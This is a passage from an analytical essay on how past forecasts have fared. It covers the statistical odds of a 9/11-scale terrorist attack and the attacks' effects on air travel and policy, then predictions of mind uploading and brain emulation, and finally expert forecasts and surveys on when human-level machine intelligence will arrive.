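where α is a constant estimated from the data, here about 2.4. Each doubling of the death toll makes attacks about 2.6 times rarer. For x = 2,749 the share is about 0.00038, or one severe attack in 2,600. The database contains 994 severe attacks, so the expected number on this scale is 994 × 0.00038, or about 0.38. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

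This calculation is simplified. For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard resampled the data 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty in α and also tried two other heavy-tailed curves. The last column of the table converts each probability p into a constant yearly rate, −ln(1 − p)/40.

| Curve | Chance in 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 0.3% |
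| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 0.5% |
| Power law, from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% | 0.9% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% | 1.1% |

The 11–35% range that Clauset and Woodard give as their result covers only their central estimates. With the uncertainty intervals included, the range is 6% to 67%. Even 6% is too high to call the attack a statistical anomaly.

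At these rates, an attack on this scale happens somewhere in the world once every 90 to 340 years on average, which means a 3% to 10% chance in any given decade. That risk is easily high enough to justify stronger cockpit doors, but the rates could not have been used to predict the year, because a constant rate makes an attack as likely in 1975 as in 2001.

Someone could have made a similar estimate before the attacks. When Clauset and Woodard used only data through 1997, which covered mainly international terrorism, they estimated a 48% chance of such an attack over the 40-year period. Like the later estimates, this figure depends on extending a curve far beyond the largest attack in the data.

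The implications for the United States are also less clear. For attacks in developed countries, the estimate was 3% when Clauset and Woodard let the method choose where the tail began, and 23% when they used only attacks with at least 10 deaths. In their *Rejoinder* (2013) to comments on the paper, they acknowledge that there is no clear statistical way to choose between tail models that disagree. They prefer the power law partly because researchers have proposed mechanisms that could produce it. One of the comments, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), questions whether anyone can usefully predict such rare events from past history alone.

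The calculation also assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same, but the number of deadly attacks per year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard therefore made three forecasts for 2012 to 2021. They put the chance of another attack this large at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000. No attack that large occurred, which fits the first two forecasts better than the third, but a single decade is far too short to test them properly.

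### What happened to air travel

Air travel should show the effect of the attacks more clearly than almost any other trend. In early 2001 the FAA expected US airlines to carry about a billion passengers a year by around 2010. The approximate totals below come from the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The bureau began counting more small airlines in late 2002, so the totals slightly overstate the recovery.

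| Year | Passengers on US airlines (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 666 |
| 2001 | 622 |
| 2002 | 613 |
| 2005 | 739 |
| 2007 | 770 |
| 2009 | 704 |
| 2010 | 720 |

The total for 2010 was 28% below the forecast, but the attacks explain only part of this. A recession had begun in March 2001, six months before them, and business travel was already weakening. In a 2005 study, the economists Harumi Ito and Darin Lee used monthly data to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the economy. They estimated that the attacks initially reduced demand by more than 30% and were still reducing it by about 7.4% in November 2003.

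If that loss had lasted until 2010, it would explain about a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably came from later shocks, including the SARS epidemic of 2003, the oil price spike of 2008 and the financial crisis. Annual passenger numbers fell by 66 million between 2007 and 2009, compared with 53 million between 2000 and 2002. The FAA may also have overestimated underlying growth.

The result is similar when measured in years. Reaching a billion passengers by 2010 required growth of about 4% a year, so a permanent loss of 7.4% would delay that milestone by about two years. In 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, American airlines still carried only about 925 million passengers, so the forecast was at least ten years too early. The attacks can account for perhaps two of those years.

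Some of the loss came from the government's response rather than fear of flying. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated in 2007 that the new baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. This estimate overlaps with Ito and Lee's, so the two cannot be added.

### Computing and the effects through policy

The main computing trends show no break in September 2001. The combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers roughly doubled between June 2001 and June 2002, from about 109 trillion calculations per second to about 220 trillion, much as it had in earlier years. Internet traffic also kept growing at its earlier pace, and technology shares had begun falling well before the attacks. Yearly or half-yearly figures could hide an interruption of a few weeks, but one that short would hardly matter to a long-range forecast.

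The attacks had their largest effects through political decisions. Congress expanded surveillance powers in October 2001 and created the Transportation Security Administration in November. A year later it created the Department of Homeland Security, which took in all the agencies that the Hart-Rudman Commission had wanted to combine. CSIS's *Five Years After 9/11* counts the military campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq as part of the same response. US defense spending rose from about $305 billion in 2001 to $694 billion in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. Anyone extending the trend of the 1990s, when the United States was cutting its military after the Cold War, would have missed the increase.

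Some of that money made drones spread faster. Before the attacks, officials were still debating whether to use the Predator drone unarmed to find Osama bin Laden or wait until it carried a missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American military had 167 drones in 2002 and nearly 7,500 in 2010, most of them small. Drones already existed, and the armed forces would probably have bought more of them anyway, but two long wars greatly increased demand.

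Knowing about the attacks in advance would not have been enough to forecast that increase. The invasion of Afghanistan followed within a month and was fairly predictable, because al Qaeda was based there. The invasion of Iraq depended on further decisions over the next eighteen months, which a forecaster would also have had to predict.

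## How have predictions of mind uploading fared?

Most predicted dates for uploading a human mind are still in the future, so nobody can judge them yet. The predictions whose dates have passed were mostly about earlier steps. Those about computing power did well, but those about simulating brains failed, even for a worm's brain.

### The dated predictions

The roboticist Hans Moravec described uploading in detail in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a simulation one thin layer at a time, checking each layer before removing the tissue. Moravec predicted dates for the computers but not for the operation. He estimated the brain's power at about 10 trillion calculations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both happened early. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer performed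 about 1,000 trillion calculations per second and cost roughly $100 million, so $10 million bought around ten times the power Moravec thought necessary. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed 10 trillion in about 2017.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for mind uploading. The same year, Ian Pearson, who led the futurology unit at the telecom company BT, told the Observer that rich people would be able to download their minds by 2050 and that everyone else would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080.

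Pearson also said that Sony's PlayStation 5 would probably be as powerful as a human brain. The console came out in 2020 and performs about 10 trillion calculations per second. That matches Moravec's estimate for the brain but is one two-thousandth of the estimate Kurzweil used in 1999, so whether Pearson was right depends on which estimate we use.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told a TED conference in July 2009 that his field could build a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Even if Markram had succeeded, he would have simulated a generic human brain, not copied a particular person's mind.

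The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, set four targets, the first a remote-controlled robot and the last a body made of light. David Dalrymple, who ran a project called Nemaload to emulate the roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons), made the most precise prediction. He wrote in 2011 that he expected to finish in two to three years and would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

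| Forecast | Prediction | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Uploading by robot surgeon, with dates only for the computers | Too vague to judge (the computers arrived early) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Uploading by the end of the 2030s | Pending |
| Pearson, 2005 | Uploading for the rich by 2050, routine by 2075–2080 | Pending |
| Pearson, 2005 | PlayStation 5 as powerful as a brain | Too vague to judge |
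| Markram, 2009 | Simulated human brain by 2019 | Missed |
| Dalrymple, 2011 | Worm emulation by about 2014, almost certainly by 2020 | Missed |
| 2045 Initiative | Robot body controlled by a person's brain, 2015–2020 | Too vague to judge (laboratories had partial versions) |
| 2045 Initiative | Human brain transplanted into a robot body, 2020–2025 | Missed |
| 2045 Initiative | Personality transferred to an artificial brain, 2030–2035 | Pending |
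| 2045 Initiative | Hologram-like body, 2040–2045 | Pending |

The missed predictions were all too early. Markram's is already off by at least seven years, and Dalrymple's by at least twelve if we count from the date he expected to finish. But until uploading happens, any prediction that misses its date must be too early, so we cannot tell from these cases whether forecasters of uploading are usually too early.

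### Do people date uploading within their own lifetimes?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected the public predictions she could find of when uploading would arrive. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later recalled that she plotted the predicted dates against the years the forecasters would turn seventy, and that they matched in every case. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, generalized this into the Maes-Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favorable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. The obvious explanation is wishful thinking, since people who die before uploading arrives can't benefit from it.

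The evidence for the law is anecdotal, consisting mainly of Brooks's account of a small group that Maes had picked herself. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the pattern in 95 predictions of human-level AI and found many dates well before or well after the forecaster's expected death. This is good evidence against a general law, but weaker evidence about uploading, because forecasters have more personal reason to hope for uploading than for human-level AI.

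The predictions in the table don't settle the matter either. Itskov, born in 1980, would be about 65 in 2045. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 91 at the end of 2039, although he expects medicine to keep him alive much longer than usual. Some matches could also be coincidental. A 45-year-old who thinks a technology is 25 years away will name the year he turns 70 without having thought about death. A better test would compare forecasts made in the same year by people of different ages. If wishful thinking sets their dates, the older ones should expect uploading sooner.

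### A different date for each level of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain, from broad mental functions down to quantum interactions. They calculated when computers could handle most of these levels rather than giving a single date. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where both were researchers.

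The right level depends on what they call scale separation. A new machine can run an old computer's programs by copying its logic operations and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because small differences in the currents don't change the logic. A brain might have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse (the connection between two neurons), below which a simple rule could replace the chemistry. If it doesn't, emulation at any practical level will fail. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the right level lay between the first and third rows of the table below.

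| What the simulation tracks | Calculations per second | Date on the fast trend | Date on the slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Also the concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

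For the second row, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 compartments in the brain, 1,000 calculations to update each one and 10,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^22. On the fast trend, taken from supercomputers, available computing power grows tenfold every 3.7 years. On the slow one, from ordinary computers, it takes 6.4 years. If the requirement turns out to be r times larger than expected, the date moves by

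delay = D × log₁₀(r)

where D is 3.7 or 6.4 years. Going from the first row to the second multiplies the requirement by 10,000 and so costs about 15 years on the fast trend and 26 on the slow one. Choosing the wrong level can therefore shift the date much more than a tenfold error within one level.

They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if emulating the brain at the electrical level is enough. The slow trend supports this only for a project with a very large budget. It gives a date of 2068 for a budget of $1 million and 2049 for $1 billion.

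On its fast trend, the roadmap predicted a computer capable of 10^18 calculations per second by 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom labeled the fast-trend dates as what $1 million would buy, but the figures actually follow the growth of the world's most powerful supercomputer, which cost about a hundred times as much. No publicly ranked machine reached 10^18 calculations per second until the American supercomputer Frontier did in 2022, so the prediction was three years too early even for the world's most powerful machine. That is a small error for an eleven-year forecast, but as Sandberg and Bostrom made clear, an emulation needs more than a fast enough computer.

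### Sandberg's model of the other requirements

Six years later, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the missing requirements. A Monte Carlo model draws random values for everything uncertain, calculates the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures, each in the same way:

1. He drew a level of detail, centered on the electrical level, and worked out the computing power it needs.
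2. He drew a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. He drew an S-shaped curve for the future price of computing, fitted to a random resample of past data, and found the year when the budget would buy enough.
4. He drew a year within the next three decades for serious scanning research to start, then added around ten years for success, give or take ten.
5. He drew a separate and much less certain delay, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

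Emulation needs hardware, scanning and neuroscience, so in the model it arrives in the year when the last of the three is ready. The model has no separate date for funding, which it includes through the computing budget.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of data on past computing prices. All the dates below assume that emulation arrives at some point.

| Result | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
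| Median date | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Futures in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

The older data give a median five years earlier than the main data, but that median leaves out the half of their futures in which computers never become good enough. If we count those futures, the older data give only about a 25% chance of an emulation by 2059, while the main data give about 40% by 2064. Anyone who quotes a median date from a model like this should also quote the chance that the event never happens. Sandberg warned against taking his 20% as a serious estimate of that chance, and the model does not allow for the possibility that brains are impossible to emulate for some other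 reason.

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that an early version of Sandberg's model had computing costs approaching an absolute floor by about 2040. This is a good objection to the older data. With the main data, which Sandberg adopted in a later version, the S-curves flatten at a far higher level of computing power, but the median date moves by only five years. The date therefore depends heavily on Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience. He acknowledged that the model largely combines his own guesses, and recommended taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

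The model is more useful for asking what happens if one requirement lags behind the others. If hardware comes last, researchers would emulate mice and monkeys years before people, which would give everyone plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, powerful enough computers would already exist when the breakthrough came, possibly after decades of apparent failure. A single project might then be able to run thousands of emulations, or very fast ones, almost immediately.

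### Which trends ran ahead and which fell behind

Seventeen years after the roadmap, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) measured progress in recording brain activity, mapping connections and simulating the result. A complete map of the connections in a nervous system is called a connectome.

| | Worm | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
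| Neurons | 300 | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Activity recorded at once | About half of all neurons | Nearly the whole brain, but without separating every neuron | About 1 million neurons, or 1% | Tiny samples in hospital patients |
| Connections mapped | About ten complete connectomes | Complete brain, and a complete central nervous system | 1 cubic millimeter, or 0.2% of the brain | 1 cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain |
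| Best simulations | 136 neurons steering a simulated body | About 127,000 neurons, tested on feeding and grooming | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring | Brain-sized networks without a real person's wiring |

Neural recording improved faster than its past trend suggested. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, the number would have grown roughly fivefold between 2008 and 2025. Instead, electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons to several thousand. Optical methods did better still, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the overall flow of data, counting both neurons and sampling speed, grew about a hundredfold. Someone who extrapolated the old trend would have expected recordings on today's scale to arrive much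 later than they did.

Recording is nevertheless the furthest from what a human emulation would need. Nobody has recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends) from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The methods that cover the most neurons are usually too slow to detect single spikes, and most experiments last minutes or hours. In mammals, light also cannot reach most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of a mammal's brain to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future because of these physical limits. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) had named tiny probes for recording inside the living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors in whether emulation would arrive by 2063.

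Mapping has no such physical barrier, because researchers do it on dead tissue and can take as long as they like. The obstacle is cost, which fell from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome of 1986 to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammal neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of zebrafish larvae.

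That fall in cost, from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, means that the cost halved about every 5.3 years. At that pace, a human connectome would cost $1 billion in the 2090s. But the human labor needed for each fly neuron fell from 11.2 hours in a 2018 project to 19 minutes in one described in 2021, halving about every seven months. If the whole cost fell that quickly, a human connectome would reach that price in the early 2030s. Both projections rest on only two data points, and the second is especially doubtful because most of the saving came when software took over the tracing from people, which can happen only once. Still, the sixty-year gap between them shows how little the cost record helps to predict the date.

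Raw computing power is no longer the main problem for simple models of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the memory requirement at 1–2 terabytes for a mouse brain and 1–3 petabytes for a human one. The human figure equals the memory of roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of the best AI chips of 2025, and AI companies already ran clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Moving data between the chips fast enough is harder. Simulating a human brain with simple models would also take about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for the electrical level. If emulation turns out to need that level of detail, hardware could become the bottleneck again.

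In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely causes of delay, if researchers pursued emulation successfully. By 2025 researchers instead lacked data about how real neurons behave. A connectome contains the wiring, but not the strength of each synapse or the way each neuron responds, and nobody can reliably work these out from the wiring alone. Their roadmap listed this as an open question, but its dates didn't depend on the answer, because computing power was the only part of the problem with a long, regular trend to extrapolate.

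### The worm and the fly

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to at least attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Researchers have had the connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and a modern laptop can simulate its roughly 300 neurons. If the wiring diagram and computing power were enough, someone would have emulated the worm decades ago.

One difficulty is that signals don't always follow the wiring. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from those predicted from the connectome, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Worms of the same age can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections, so a map of one worm may not explain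 the behavior of another.

The best models of the worm are still partial. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 neurons inside a virtual body that crawls toward food in a realistic zigzag, but it reproduces only that behavior. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity about 20 steps (15 seconds) ahead. They estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms.

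Work on the fly has progressed faster. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 127,400 neurons from a complete map of a fly's brain. They treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such a simple model and suggests that wiring explains a good deal about some circuits. But the model is inactive unless stimulated, leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, and was tested on only a small part of what flies do.

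In March 2026 Eon Systems, a brain emulation company in which Shiu owns shares, released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding, and promoted it as a brain upload. In its technical account, Eon more modestly described connecting Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, and using the activity of selected neurons to steer the body's movements.

The strongest reason not to call the model an "upload" is that the brain map behind it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that control the legs. Other software therefore had to turn a few signals from the brain into steps. Whether it is even a whole-brain model depends on the definition. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, set the threshold at 90% of the brain's neurons in their paper and 95% on their website, and the model has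 about 91%.

Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a more convincing test, in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Passing it would show that the emulation was a copy of that particular animal, which is what uploading means. Eon's demonstration didn't attempt this, so it is better described as a useful simulation of a typical fly.

### What neuroscientists expect

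In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie published *What are memories made of?*, a survey of 312 neuroscientists, including memory specialists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. The median respondent gave a probability of around 40% that someone could in principle create an emulation from a well-preserved brain.

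Their median dates for the first emulations were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The worm date is about thirty years later than Dalrymple had expected, and the human date is 61 years later than the median in Sandberg's model.

The sixty-year gap between the neuroscientists' dates for uploading a mouse and a human is more informative than the dates themselves. By the roadmap's estimate, a mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human one, so computers should be powerful enough to emulate it only 11 to 19 years earlier. The neuroscientists evidently expected something other than computing power to limit progress, and the slow progress in recording and mapping mammal brains supports that view. Their exact dates deserve much less trust, because studying memory gives a scientist no special skill at predicting events a century away, and experts have a poor record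 of predicting when technologies will arrive. Faster AI tools for tracing neurons, or for inferring how they behave from their structure, could also bring the human date much closer to the mouse's.

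## How have predictions of human-level machine intelligence fared?

The most famous early predictions of human-level machine intelligence were decades too early. Researchers who answered surveys usually gave later dates, some of which may turn out to be too late. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of it arriving by 2042, 19 years earlier than the date in the 2016 survey. How accurate any of these forecasts is depends on what counts as human-level, and in September 2026 people began to argue about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already qualifies.

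### The early dated predictions

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The machine would have to fool people only 30% of the time, which requires much less than human-level intelligence.

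No computer managed this by 2000. At a 2014 event in London, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of the judges, but the persona excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a better test in 2025. Participants chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes, then judged which was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a character, 73% of the time. Turing was therefore 14 or 25 years too early, depending on which result we accept. He had expected the program to need about a billion bits of storage, and ordinary computers had that much by 2000, so the hardware was ready long before the other requirements were met, as with brain emulation.

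Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after their deadline. In a 1965 book, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction, which clearly failed, described something close to AI Impacts' current definition of human-level machine intelligence.

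Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. "A generation" is imprecise, but he can hardly have meant later than the 1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so it is fairer to judge him by the 1967 prediction.

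The statistician I. J. Good was more careful, writing in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. It didn't, but a single failure is weak evidence against a forecast that close to even odds. If Good meant 55%, his Brier score was 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

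Later forecasters mostly chose dates that have not arrived yet. Hans Moravec, whose forecasts of computing power turned out well, wrote in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it, under rules that give each of three judges two hours with every candidate.

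| Forecast | Prediction | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machine fools 30% of questioners for five minutes by about 2000 | Missed by 14 or 25 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion by 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Did not happen |
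| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved within a generation | Missed on any normal reading |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | Pending |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Too vague to judge (his outer limit is 2030) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Pending under the rules of his bet |

The forecasts about Turing's game and chess are the most useful cases because both events eventually happened, so we can measure how far too early the forecasts were. For the other failed forecasts, such as those about uploading, we know only that they were too early.

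### A more cautious survey from 1972

These predictions are famous partly because they were bold. In 1972 Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, asked more than sixty British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The options were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, whereas Simon's forecast had only 13 years left at the time.

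Michie's survey offered only coarse choices, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to pick either 20 or 50. The median respondent may also have been too early, unless we count the AI of the 2020s as having adult human intelligence. But the survey is good evidence against the common story that AI researchers of that period all thought they were about to succeed. Someone in 1972 who relied on the survey rather than the public predictions would have had a much more accurate estimate.

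### Is it always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organization, had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. He left the date unchanged if the forecast was about AI slightly below or above the human level. For a survey he used the median answer, so Michie's sixty-odd respondents apparently counted as one prediction, with the same weight as one remark by a journalist.

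The predictions most often gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33 (39%). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. That assessment seems right, because about two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside this range. Seven forecasters chose years after 2100, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

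The 95 predictions come mostly from different people, so the pattern doesn't show that individuals kept postponing their dates by always saying "twenty years". It could also arise if people who expect AI within a few decades are much more likely to publish a prediction than people who expect it in two centuries.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala therefore suspected that newer predictions had the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only short forecasts had had time to fail. For example, a 1970 prediction that human-level AI would take sixty years could not have failed by 2012.

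### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a result many people found striking. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", the same number that the paper had counted as expert predictions.

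"Expert authority" apparently covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert, while the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Minsky was counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions but not others. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but that people could no longer learn much about experts from the finding.

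Armstrong and Sotala both agreed there was an error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published the spreadsheet. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using four groups. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

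| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers resemble futurists, and other AI researchers are more cautious than either. This fits Michie's result and probably also reflects who chooses to work on AGI, since people who think it is a century away have less reason to make it their career.

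The finding about dates 15 to 25 years ahead still holds, but more weakly. Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. For the other AI researchers, if the 77% of predictions within 75 years were spread evenly, about 15% of all predictions would fall in that window, but 27% did. The study no longer supports the claim that experts know no more than anyone else. It doesn't support the opposite claim either, because nobody has shown that the experts' dates were more accurate.

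### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same question, including those who would never publish a date. Müller and Bostrom ran one such survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked respondents when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median date they gave for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050.

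AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. Its term is high-level machine intelligence, which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when this will happen, assuming that science continues without major disruption. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the forecast dates from all four surveys for the question about tasks.

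| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers later described the 2023 survey's date for tasks as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies that the previous date was 2060 rather than 2059. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that it changed the definition and many of the questions, so its dates don't belong in this series.

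Over eight years, the predicted wait for machines that can do every task fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. It would have fallen by only eight if respondents had learned nothing new and kept to the same date, and not at all if they had kept giving the same number of years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also began inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, so a small part of the change could come from who answered. A sceptic could add that 18 years is in the middle of the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most common in predictions.

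AI Impacts published the latest figures in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate before it removed people invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the researchers think the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Those employees might well give earlier dates. People with strong views about AI may also be more likely to reply, although in 2023 most groups the researchers could compare responded at similar rates.

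### How much the wording matters

Researchers in the 2024 survey expected machines to be able to do every task 56 years before every occupation could be automated. This makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so every occupation should be automatable by the time machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, but it says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

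Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for tasks moved slightly earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 survey as evidence that framing strongly affects the answers, though it mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's looser definition to that survey. It also warns that people who choose to study AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

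AI Impacts also varies the question format. It asks some people for the year in which the chance of human-level machine intelligence will reach 50%, and others for the chance that it will arrive within a fixed number of years. The second format tends to produce later dates.

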